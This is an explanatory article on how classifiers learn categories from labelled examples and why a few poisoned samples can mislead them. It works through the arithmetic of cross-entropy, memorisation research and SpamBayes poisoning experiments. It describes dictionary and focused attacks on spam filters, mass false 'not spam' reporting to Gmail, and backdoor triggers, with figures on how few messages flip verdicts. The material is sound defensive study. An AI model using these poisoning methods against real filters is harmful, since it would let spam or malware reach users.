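# How neural classifiers infer categories from examples, and why a few poisoned samples can mislead them

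## How a neural network infers a category from examples

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, a file as malicious or harmless, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Developers gather labeled examples, called the training set, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Security products use neural classifiers and simpler statistical ones because junk mail and malicious software change faster than people can write rules by hand.

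A neural classifier learns its categories from training examples, so anyone who can get examples into the training set can change how it classifies. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and an example placed or altered for this purpose is a poisoned sample. The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs ranges from a handful to a great many. The difference is mostly a matter of arithmetic, starting with what the network computes.

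### From an input to a probability

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The last layer produces one score per category.

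A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) explains the formula and the statistics behind it. Softmax turns any set of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so the form of the output doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. Whether "66.5% cat" can be trusted depends on the network's weights, which come from training.

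Classifiers are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, a measure of the network's error. The loss on each example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the example's label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss for the training set is the average over its examples. Berzal shows that the weights that minimise this average are also the ones that make the observed labels most probable.

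Gradient descent does the minimising. The procedure draws a random batch of examples, works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the step as

θ_new = θ_old − η∇ℓ

where θ stands for the weights, η for the size of the step and ∇ℓ for the slopes of the loss. Then the procedure draws another batch, and so on through many passes over the data.

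Berzal derives that, at the output layer, each example contributes to the training step in proportion to its label minus the network's prediction. Suppose the network gives a certain kind of file a 90% probability of being malicious. Another such file labeled "malicious" (1) gives a difference of 0.1, which pushes the output up, while the same file labeled "harmless" (0) gives a difference of -0.9, which pushes it down. The label that contradicts the prediction therefore has nine times as much effect as the one that confirms it, and the training procedure cannot distinguish a contradictory label that corrects an error from one that somebody planted.

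Learning from examples is useful only if future inputs resemble past ones. Formally, the assumption is that training examples and new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. It often holds, at least for a while, but an attacker who writes some of the training examples deliberately breaks it.

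### The prediction is a label frequency

Now take a group of training inputs that the network cannot tell apart, k of them with the label A and m with the label B. The network must give all of them the same probability p of being A. Their combined loss is

L(p) = −k log p − m log(1 − p)

Its slope is −k/p + m/(1 − p), which is zero when k(1 − p) = mp, and that rearranges to

p = k/(k + m)

The second derivative, k/p² + m/(1 − p)², is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so this is the only minimum. Training settles where k(1 − p) = mp because the pushes described above cancel there, with k examples each pushing up by 1 − p and m examples each pushing down by p.

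So the prediction that minimizes the loss is the share of the group labeled A. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result for any number of outcomes: in a fixed context, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the relative frequencies of the labels observed there.

Five false B labels against 4,000 genuine A labels leave p at 99.9%. Against 40 genuine labels, the same five lower p to 88.9%, and against four they lower it to 44.4%, which flips the predicted category. The result depends on the number of genuine labels as well as false ones, but the size of the whole training set does not appear in the formula. If the set holds a million examples, the poisoning rate (poisoned samples as a share of all samples) is 0.0005% in all three cases.

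Ordinary training produces something close to the formula. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that networks first pass through a stage in which their outputs ignore the input and match the overall frequencies of the labels, which is k/(k + m) with the entire training set treated as one group. Class proportions also affect the finished model. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a classifier with several categories is sensitive to the proportions in its training data, which is a problem when the true proportions, or base rates, in the field are unknown.

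The formula is still an idealisation, because real inputs are rarely identical. A network can usually find some difference between two photographs or two files, and it can then fit both labels exactly instead of averaging them. The result then depends on how far the influence of each example spreads. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) calls this coupling, meaning that the prediction on one member of a subpopulation (a group of similar inputs, such as one species of bird) is correlated with the prediction on a random other member. He shows that coupling holds for nearest-neighbour rules and, under some conditions, for linear classifiers, and argues that it is likely to hold for deep networks too.

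Coupling lets genuine neighbours correct a false label, but it also lets a false label spoil the predictions for its neighbours. Feldman points out that a mislabelled example from a well-populated group does little harm to a good learner, because the other labels in the group reveal the right answer. When an example is the only one of its kind, nothing else in the training set indicates whether its label is right, and the learner may do best to accept it. This problem leads to his main theorem, that accurate prediction on data with many rare groups requires memorising such single examples. The ratio k/(k + m) is therefore a guide to which label prevails and roughly by how much, with k and m standing for the weight of *similar* examples.

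### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether a network would resist labels that make no sense. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They kept the images, the network, the training procedure and its settings the same. The labels now had no relation to the images, so a picture of a frog was as likely to be labeled "truck" as anything else.

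A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on training images with random labels but only 9.78% on test images, which is no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also reached 100% on the training set, but it scored 85.75% on the test images. Training accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a network can classify new images.

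The result also held for larger images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the networks fitted those too.

A network that fits arbitrary labels is memorising them, which means it predicts an example's label correctly only because that example was in the training set. A network that can memorise a million arbitrary labels can also memorise fifty false ones, so high training accuracy is no evidence that the labels are correct.

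Training on random labels can still teach a network something about images, though not about categories such as frogs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes experiments that trained networks on random labels and then on new images. The first stage sometimes helped the second because the weights had aligned with the main directions in which the images vary.

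The partly corrupted versions of the experiment are more relevant to poisoning than the fully random one. In these, Zhang and colleagues gave each image a random label with some fixed probability. The networks again fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The counting argument may explain why the rise was gradual. If half the CIFAR-10 images receive a random label, about 55% of the images in any group still carry the right one (a random draw picks it one time in ten), while each wrong label gets about 5%. The correct label therefore keeps a wide lead in every group, but an attacker need not spread false labels so evenly.

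### Why networks generalise anyway

If a network can fit anything, even nonsense, then its ability to fit the training data doesn't explain why it generalises, meaning that it predicts correctly on inputs that were not in the training set. Something must also favour useful fits over useless ones.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a soft preference for simple solutions explains this behaviour, and that it is not specific to neural networks. He illustrates this with a polynomial that has terms up to the 150th power, trained with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power. When the training points lie along a line, the model returns very nearly a line because large coefficients on the high powers are heavily penalised. It can still bend through every point of pure noise, since the penalty discourages high powers without ruling them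 out. This reproduces the behaviour of the image networks in a model that can be written on one line. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from weighted similarity to the training points, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with partly corrupted labels.

He supports the intuition with a family of theorems. They show, roughly, that the error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most the training error plus a term that grows with the model's compressed size and shrinks with the number of examples. For one network with millions of weights, a bound of this type guarantees with 95% confidence that the CIFAR-10 error is below 16.6%, which is fairly low for a guaranteed bound.

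Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this explains much. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to generalisation, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds. How simple that model is depends on the language used to describe it. They concede that the compression bounds are real theorems, but say the bounds are tight only when models that fit the data also compress well under the chosen description, which is an assumption about the world. Zhang and colleagues' own paper had already given a reason for caution. For linear models, gradient descent tends towards the perfect fit with the smallest weights, a natural candidate for the "simplest" fit. Yet on a collection of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step that cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% raised the size of that solution from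 about 220 to 390. Even *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which finds a strong simplicity bias in deep networks, leaves open the full question of why they generalise.

Wilson's description of what happens seems right, and the objection is to the claim that it explains why. The description is enough for understanding poisoning. The preference operates among functions that fit the supplied labels, even if those labels are false, so it can favor a short rule such as "Files that contain this string are harmless" whether or not the rule is correct.

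### Agreement with labels, and nothing else

People often say that neural classifiers work "without understanding". Here the phrase means only that training does not check why an input belongs to its category. The loss falls when the outputs agree with the labels, and no term in it depends on the reason.

Researchers dispute whether neural networks form real concepts, but the argument does not depend on the answer. Suppose a network has developed an internal feature that responds to malicious behaviour in files with perfect reliability. If five files of a new and rare kind are falsely labelled "harmless", gradient descent will still lower the loss by moving the output for such files towards "harmless". A good concept might well make poisoning harder, because the network could apply evidence from many other files to a rare one, but it would still have no second source of labels to check against.

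Because training does not distinguish causes from correlations, a classifier can also fail without an attacker by learning a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. The hospital and the signs of infection were both good predictors in the training data, and nothing in the data showed which one the developers intended the classifier to use. Testing on more scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since the token appears on those too.

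### What an average hides

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, examples held back from training. Geirhos and colleagues observe that, to score well on average, a model only has to be approximately right on the inputs that make up most of the distribution, so it can be wrong about all the others.

Suppose a classifier gets 98% of a 100,000-input test set right, including all 50 inputs from a rare class (a category with very few examples compared with the others). Poisoning then makes it get all 50 wrong and changes nothing else. Accuracy falls by 50/100,000, or 0.05 percentage points, to 97.95%. With a test set of this size, random sampling alone shifts a measured accuracy of 98% by about 0.04 points (one standard error), so a developer who saw the drop would have no reason to look into it, even though the classifier no longer works for anyone who relies on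 it to catch the rare class.

Reporting accuracy separately for each class would show a fall from 100% to zero, but only if the vulnerable group has its own label. A single malware family within the class "malicious" often has none, so nobody computes its accuracy. And if developers randomly split a contaminated collection into training and test sets, some poisoned samples end up in the test set, where predictions that match their labels count as correct.

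### Kinds of poisoning, and evasion

Attackers poison models for different purposes. Jagielski and colleagues classify these attacks by two measures: target damage, which is the harm to the model's performance on the inputs the attacker cares about, and collateral damage, which is the harm to its performance on all other inputs.

An availability attack aims to make the classifier generally useless. The damage shows up in average accuracy, and causing it takes many poisoned samples, because they have to outweigh genuine examples across the whole range of inputs. A targeted attack affects only one input, or a few, that the attacker has chosen in advance. For example, the attacker may want a particular file to be classified as harmless.

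A subpopulation attack lies between these extremes. It makes the classifier fail on a group of similar inputs, including ones that did not exist at the time of the attack, while accuracy on other inputs stays roughly the same. The attacker does not have to modify these inputs for the classifier to get them wrong. The counting argument describes this case most directly, with k as the number of genuine examples of the group.

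A backdoor is in effect a planted shortcut, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so testing it on clean data does not reveal the backdoor. Jagielski and colleagues noted in 2020 that published backdoor and availability attacks assumed control of a relatively large part of the training data, such as 10% or 20%. That assumption makes sense for availability attacks, but backdoors may need far less, because if no genuine example contains the trigger, k is zero and no genuine example directly counteracts the poisoned samples. Genuine examples still counteract them indirectly, since an input with a trigger otherwise looks like many genuine ones, and the strength of that effect has to be determined by experiment.

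Evasion differs from poisoning, although the two can look the same to a victim. The evader leaves the training set and the model alone and changes the input, for instance by rewriting a malicious file until the classifier calls it harmless. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also separates evasion from poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A backdoor attack has elements of both, because the attacker alters the training data and later puts a trigger in the input. Removing the poisoned samples and retraining from scratch repairs a poisoned model, if somebody can find them. Retraining this way doesn't help against evasion, because the evader never changed the training data.

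## Spam filters that learn from the mail they receive

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter from the early 2000s that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. Unlike a neural network, it counts the messages in which each word occurs and puts the counts through a fixed formula, so a person can calculate by hand how many poisoned samples it takes to change how it classifies a message.

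### The score of a single word

SpamBayes first splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words from the body plus pieces of the header. It then gives every token a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). The formula comes from Robinson (2003), in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. For each word, let b be the share of all spam messages that contain it and g the share of all legitimate messages that contain it. Then

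p = b/(b + g)

When the training set has equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, p equals the ratio k/(k + m) from the previous section, where k is the number of spam messages containing the word and m is the number of legitimate messages containing it. Robinson used shares instead of raw counts so that words don't score higher just because a person receives a lot of spam.

The ratio is too extreme for rare words. If a word has occurred in one message, and that message was spam, p is 1, yet nobody would conclude that the word can only occur in spam. Robinson therefore pulls the ratio towards a neutral value:

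f = (s x + n p)/(s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for a word with no history, and s is the weight of that assumption. This is equivalent to adding s imaginary messages that contain the word, a fraction x of them spam. Robinson suggested starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. The SpamBayes developers also tried s = 0.45 in test runs that Peters (2002) discussed on their mailing list. At that setting, the assumption has less than half the weight of a real message, and a single spam message gives a new word a score of 0.84.

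Suppose a filter with these settings has learned from 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages. One rare word, perhaps the name of a small supplier, occurs in 3 legitimate messages and no spam. Its p is 0 and its n is 3, so

f = (0.45 × 0.5 + 3 × 0)/(0.45 + 3) = 0.065

Now six more spam messages arrive, all containing the word, and the filter retrains. The share b becomes 6/1,006, g stays at 3/1,000, p rises to 0.665 and n to 9, which gives

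f = (0.45 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.665)/(0.45 + 9) = 0.657

The word used to count strongly towards "legitimate" and now counts towards "spam". The same six messages do much less to words with a longer history:

| Training messages that contain the word | Score before | Score after six added spam messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 legitimate, 0 spam | 0.065 | 0.657 |
| 40 legitimate, 0 spam | 0.006 | 0.133 |
| 300 legitimate, 0 spam | 0.001 | 0.020 |
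| 300 legitimate, 300 spam | 0.500 | 0.503 |

The poisoning rate is 0.3% in every row. What differs is the genuine evidence about each word.

A larger s would protect the rare word. With s = 10, the six messages would move its score only from 0.38 to 0.58. But 0.38 is hardly evidence of anything, so the filter would have learned almost nothing from the three genuine messages. SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, the project's account of its methods, reports remarkably good results after training on very few messages. The low value of s that makes this possible also lets six messages reverse what a word indicates.

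### From word scores to a verdict

SpamBayes ignores every word with a score between 0.4 and 0.6 and combines the scores of at most 150 of the others, those furthest from 0.5 (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). The common word in the last row of the table therefore does not affect any verdict, before or after the attack.

The filter multiplies the remaining scores together. It then uses a method of the statistician R. A. Fisher to calculate H, the probability of getting a product at least that small if the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1. Words typical of legitimate mail have scores near 0, so a message full of them has a tiny product and an H close to 0. The filter repeats the calculation with 1 − f in place of f to get S, which is close to 0 for a message full of spam words. The message's score is

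I = (1 + H − S)/2

By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. When a message contains strong evidence both that it is spam and that it is legitimate, H and S are both near 0 and I is near 0.5. Robinson gives the example of a friend who forwards spam to talk about it.

Suppose a short message has only five words with scores outside the neutral band, and each has occurred in 3 legitimate messages and no spam. The message scores 0.001 and reaches the inbox. After the filter trains on six spam messages containing all five words, the score rises to 0.78 and the filter labels the message "unsure". After twelve, the score is 0.94 and the filter treats it as spam. The message's other words also affect the attack. If the message contains one more word, which has occurred in 300 legitimate messages and which the attacker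 left out of the spam, the score after six spam messages is 0.27 instead of 0.78.

### Blocking all mail, or one message

Nelson and colleagues tested such attacks on realistic mailboxes. They assumed an organisation that pools its users' mail and retrains SpamBayes regularly, for example every week. The attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, and every attack message entered the training set correctly labelled as spam. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a labelling mistake, and the harm comes from the ordinary words in the messages.

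The messages came from a public research collection of 92,189 emails, built around the archive of the energy company Enron. In the main experiment, the filter trained on 10,000 of them, half spam. The researchers then added spam messages that each contained a huge list of words likely to occur in legitimate mail, which they call a dictionary attack. Adding 101 such messages (about 1% of the training set), each listing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. A spelling dictionary with 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings that people use in email.

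Robinson's formula explains the size of the effect. With 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam ones, the attack raises the spam score of a word found in 3 legitimate messages and no spam to 0.97, but only to 0.06 if the word was in 1,500 legitimate messages. The attack therefore works mainly through the rarer words, and most messages contain some of those.

The figure of 1% also understates how much material the attacker supplied. Nelson and colleagues report that at 204 attack messages, or 2% of the mail, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original messages, so the attacker supplied roughly 86% of the words. Since SpamBayes learns word by word, the share of messages is a poor measure of how much of its evidence the attacker controls.

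Users soon notice a dictionary attack because their mail goes missing. They may then switch the filter off, which suits a spammer. Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one expected message and leave other mail alone. In their example, a contractor who wants to block a competitor's bid sends spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the names of the competing company and its products.

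For this test, the filter trained on 5,000 messages, and the researchers picked 20 legitimate ones as targets. They added 300 attack messages, or 6% of the mailbox (the paper prints 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified 32% of the targets. Twenty targets are too few to make these percentages precise, but the attacker clearly did not need to know the whole message.

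Partial guesses were enough because the scores of the guessed words rose a lot while the scores of the others fell only slightly. The others fell because the extra spam messages enlarged the total in the denominator of b. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, had tried to exploit that denominator alone. He flooded a similar filter with spam messages whose bodies held a single random string of letters, so that every real spam word would occur in a smaller share of spam. He needed 341,700 of them to get about 3% of his 3,417 real spam messages past the filter. Adding evidence about particular words takes far fewer messages than diluting the evidence about all of them.

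### Two defences and what they cost

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trains the filter with and without the new message, and compares the errors on the validation messages. The defender does this five times and discards the new message if it caused too many extra errors.

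In a preliminary experiment, this defense caught every dictionary attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, averaged over the draws. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4, so a threshold between the two figures separated the two groups.

The defense takes a lot of computation, because each incoming message requires ten small training runs and 500 test classifications before the filter can learn from it. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is also fairly narrow, so a new kind of genuine spam that borrows a lot of everyday language might land on the wrong side of the threshold.

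The defence failed against the focused attack because it measures damage to the filtering of mail the defender already has, while the attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet. A drop in average accuracy is no better a sign of this attack than it was of the rare-class failure in the previous section.

Their second defence recalculates the thresholds for "legitimate" and "spam" from the training data, because an attack that raises all scores should leave their order unchanged. With this defence, the filter no longer labelled legitimate mail as spam under a dictionary attack. But it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mailbox, so users would have had to sort most of the spam themselves.

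It is less clear that spammers ever used dictionary attacks. In a 2004 experiment mentioned in Graham-Cumming's review, Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into spam used for training. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. When Nelson and colleagues published their results, Mason (2008) forwarded them to the SpamBayes mailing list and remarked that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since the experiment. One developer's impression is weak evidence, but it fits spammers' incentives. Most spammers want their own messages to arrive, and blocking other people's mail helps only indirectly.

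### False reports to Gmail

Nelson and colleagues did not let their attacker add messages labelled as legitimate, but they noted that such messages could let spam into the inbox. That restriction doesn't hold at a webmail provider, which takes labels from users who click "Report spam" or "Not spam", because a spammer can open accounts, or take over other people's, and click the same buttons.

Bursztein, who worked at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

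He didn't disclose how many false reports the groups filed, how many accounts they used or how many genuine reports the same messages received. He also gave no measurement of the effect on the filter. The post therefore shows that attackers considered the method worth repeating, but not that it worked.

Google's later descriptions of the filter don't fill these gaps. Kumaran, in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, writes that Gmail relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback" and learns from what users do. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, announced a large language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Reviewing more reports could make false ones easier to catch, but neither Kumaran nor Wen mentions false reports.

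*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) provides better data on the scale of the practice, drawn from four months of user votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers used bots to control compromised accounts, both to send spam and to vote "not spam" on the spam those accounts received, which kept the sending addresses in use for longer. The researchers looked for clusters of accounts that behaved alike and identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

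That number matters for the protections Bursztein recommends. One is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute. This stops one account from filing a million reports but does little when the reports are spread across a million accounts. He also advises running each newly trained filter alongside the previous one on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and keeping a curated set of messages that a filter must classify correctly before it goes into use. Both checks should reveal broad damage but are unlikely to reveal a change confined to a small campaign, unless the curated set happens to contain similar messages.

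### Why the filter cannot stop listening

A provider could close this route by training the filter only once, on mail that its own staff had labelled, but the filter would soon be out of date. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007), an account by Google engineers of their own system, reports that the source and content of a dedicated campaign can change hourly, and that an effective filter has to adapt quickly to a relatively small number of samples. Such a filter must be highly sensitive to a few labels, which is also what a poisoner needs.

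Retraining is also the standard remedy for evasion. Much of what people in the 2000s called "Bayesian poisoning" was evasion, because spammers padded messages with innocent words to get past an existing filter. Graham-Cumming cites experiments in which Lowd and Meek got spam past filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Retraining defeated all their attacks, even when the retraining data contained the padded messages. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable", and advised retraining filters regularly.

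Robinson's formula shows why this works and why it has a side effect. When a filter learns from padded spam under its correct label, the scores of the padding words rise and padding stops working. But those words also occur in legitimate mail, so legitimate messages become slightly more suspect. Nelson and colleagues' attacks maximize this side effect.

User feedback would be hard to learn from even if every user were honest. According to Taylor and colleagues, many users seldom or never report spam, and those who do report only the filter's mistakes. Google's engineers therefore have to choose examples of correctly delivered mail from messages that nobody complained about. Suppose a new spam campaign reaches 1,000 inboxes and 300 recipients report it. If the other 700 copies enter the training set as legitimate mail, only 30% of the campaign's copies are labeled spam, and the filter learns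 to deliver it. To reduce this problem, the engineers use rules of thumb that they don't describe in detail.

Corrections in the other direction are even rarer, because many users hardly ever open the spam folder. Any particular kind of message therefore probably gets few genuine "not spam" clicks, which false ones can easily outnumber. This may be partly why the groups Bursztein described chose that button. Attackers have the same opportunity wherever a security product learns from material that outsiders supply, including the files that anyone can submit to shared malware-scanning services.

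### From word counts to neural filters

By 2018, according to Bursztein, Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and other components. An attacker who skews one of them still has to get past the rest, so results for SpamBayes don't necessarily apply to Gmail.

The neural component would probably respond differently to the two kinds of attack. SpamBayes adds a full count to every word in a spam message, even if it already classified that message correctly. A neural network barely changes when a label confirms its prediction, so once it classifies a dictionary attack as spam, further attack messages have little effect. The network can also learn that very long word lists are spam without treating the individual words as evidence of spam, which SpamBayes cannot do because it scores each word separately.

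False "not spam" reports contradict the network's prediction, so each one has a large effect on what the network learns. Genuine reports about the same campaign counteract them, so the risk is greatest when a campaign is new or small and few honest users have reported it.

Both types of filter can learn misleading shortcuts. Several people who tested SpamBayes trained it on current spam and old legitimate mail, and it quickly learned that a date in 2001 meant a message was legitimate. They found the mistake because SpamBayes keeps a readable score for each token. A neural filter has no such scores, and Taylor and colleagues had already written that the difficulty of explaining individual verdicts was a barrier to using such methods.

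## Why networks memorise single examples from rare groups

SpamBayes can resist a few poisoned messages only if it also learns little from a few genuine ones. Neural networks face the same trade-off, and they learn a great deal from single examples. One reason is that, by Feldman's theorem, accurate prediction on data with many rare groups requires memorising single examples from those groups.

### Groups of unknown size

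Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, or groups, whose members share a label. The class "bird", for instance, contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky, and each combination of species and view can form its own group. A few groups are common, but the many rare ones, called the long tail, together make up a substantial share of the data.

The learner receives n examples drawn at random and doesn't know how common any group is. Feldman's model draws each group's frequency at random from a fixed list, then rescales the frequencies to add up to one. Feldman also assumes that for many groups, the learner can't work out the label from other groups, so it needs to see at least one example from the group itself.

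Suppose that one training example resembles nothing else in the set. If its group has a frequency of around 1/n, more inputs of the same kind will probably turn up, so the label is worth learning. But the group may be so rare that no more examples of it will ever appear. Feldman calls the first kind of group atypical and the second an outlier. The learner cannot tell them apart because it has only one example in either case.

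A case adapted from his paper shows why the learner should fit both. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples. Half of all data comes from 25,000 groups with a frequency of 1/50,000 each, and the other half from 1.25 billion groups so small that hardly any will appear twice. The training set then contains about 9,200 lone examples from the larger groups and 25,000 from the tiny ones. Memorising all 34,200 labels wastes effort on the 25,000 but doesn't reduce accuracy. If the learner ignores them all, it has to guess the labels for 9,200 groups that supply 18% of future inputs. With two equally likely labels, it would get half of those inputs wrong, which adds about 9 percentage points to its error.

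A learner guided by standard theoretical bounds on error would ignore the lone examples. These bounds don't take into account how common each group is, so they must cover the case where every lone example is an outlier and fitting them achieves nothing.

### The price of ignoring a lone example

Let err be the expected error of a learning algorithm on new inputs and opt the lowest expected error that any algorithm could achieve. Let U be the number of lone training examples whose labels the trained classifier fails to reproduce. If all labels are correct, the theorem states that

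err ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[U]

where E[U] is the average of U over repeated draws of the data. Each unfitted lone example therefore adds at least τ₁ to the expected error.

The quantity τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group, given that exactly one of the n training examples came from it. If the group's frequency is α, the chance of seeing it exactly once is nα(1 − α)^(n−1). Averaging α over the possible frequencies, with each weighted by that chance, gives

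τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

If a group has only one training example, a classifier that gets the group wrong will, on average, misclassify a share τ₁ of all future inputs. This share is largest when much of the data comes from groups with frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If no groups have frequencies near 1/n, τ₁ is negligible and the learner can safely ignore lone examples.

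Feldman's main numerical example uses the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 items and n = 50,000 samples, the most common item makes up nearly 9% of the data, and the rarest has a frequency of about 0.09/n. An item seen exactly once has an expected frequency τ₁ of about 0.47/n. This is roughly half its 1/n share of the sample, because many items seen once are rarer than 1/n and appeared by chance.

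About 17% of the training samples, or 8,500, are the only examples of their kind. These kinds together make up 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or 8%, of future inputs. Roughly another 17% of future inputs are of kinds that never appeared in training, so any classifier has to guess on them. With ten equally common classes, a guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so the best possible error is about 15%. A classifier that ignored the lone examples would also have to guess on the 8%, which would raise its error by about 7 points, to 22%.

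These figures come from an abstract model in which the label of one item gives no information about the label of another. Real groups overlap, and a network trained on forty species of bird can often recognise a forty-first, so failing to memorise rare examples may add less error on real data. The argument extends from single items to whole groups by assuming that the network's prediction on one example is coupled to its predictions on the rest of the group. Where this coupling is weak, failing to memorise the example adds less error.

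### A definition that can be measured

To test the theory, researchers need a definition of memorisation that they can apply to an actual network. Feldman defines it for a training example with input x and label y as

mem = P[h(x) = y, trained with the example] − P[h(x) = y, trained without it]

Here h is the trained classifier. The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, for instance in the starting weights. If a network labels an ordinary picture of a frog correctly in 98% of training runs that include it and 97% of runs that leave it out, the score is 0.01. For a strange picture, the figures might be 95% and 10%, giving a score of 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

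The score measures reliance on the example, whether or not its label is true. A frog labelled "truck" can score close to 1.

The average memorisation score over the training set almost exactly equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. The CIFAR-10 network in the random-label experiment had a gap of about 14 points when trained on the true labels, so its average score was about 0.14. Memorisation is therefore a normal part of training even when the labels are correct.

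### How much image classifiers memorise

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Applying the definition directly would take about a hundred training runs for each example left out, or some five million runs for a set of 50,000. They instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training set. Of the 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, about 2,800 trained on any given image and 1,200 did not. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its memorisation score. The same networks can be used to estimate the influence of each training image on each test image, meaning how much more often networks classify the test image correctly if they trained on that training image.

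On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images, or 36%, scored above 0.25. MNIST had far fewer high-scoring images, as the theory predicts for a collection with little variety and many examples per class. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual but correctly labelled pictures, ambiguous ones and mislabelled ones.

Removing the memorised third of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed modestly more to accuracy than random ones, even though they included the mislabelled pictures.

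The effect of individual images is stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang searched for memorised training images that each raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images on ImageNet, involving 2.9% of the test images, and 1,015 on CIFAR-100, involving 8.9%. In nearly nine out of ten cases, only one training image had an effect of this size on the test image.

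They then retrained the CIFAR-100 network without the training images from these pairs. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, almost entirely because of these images. For many of them, a correct prediction had depended largely on the label of one training image.

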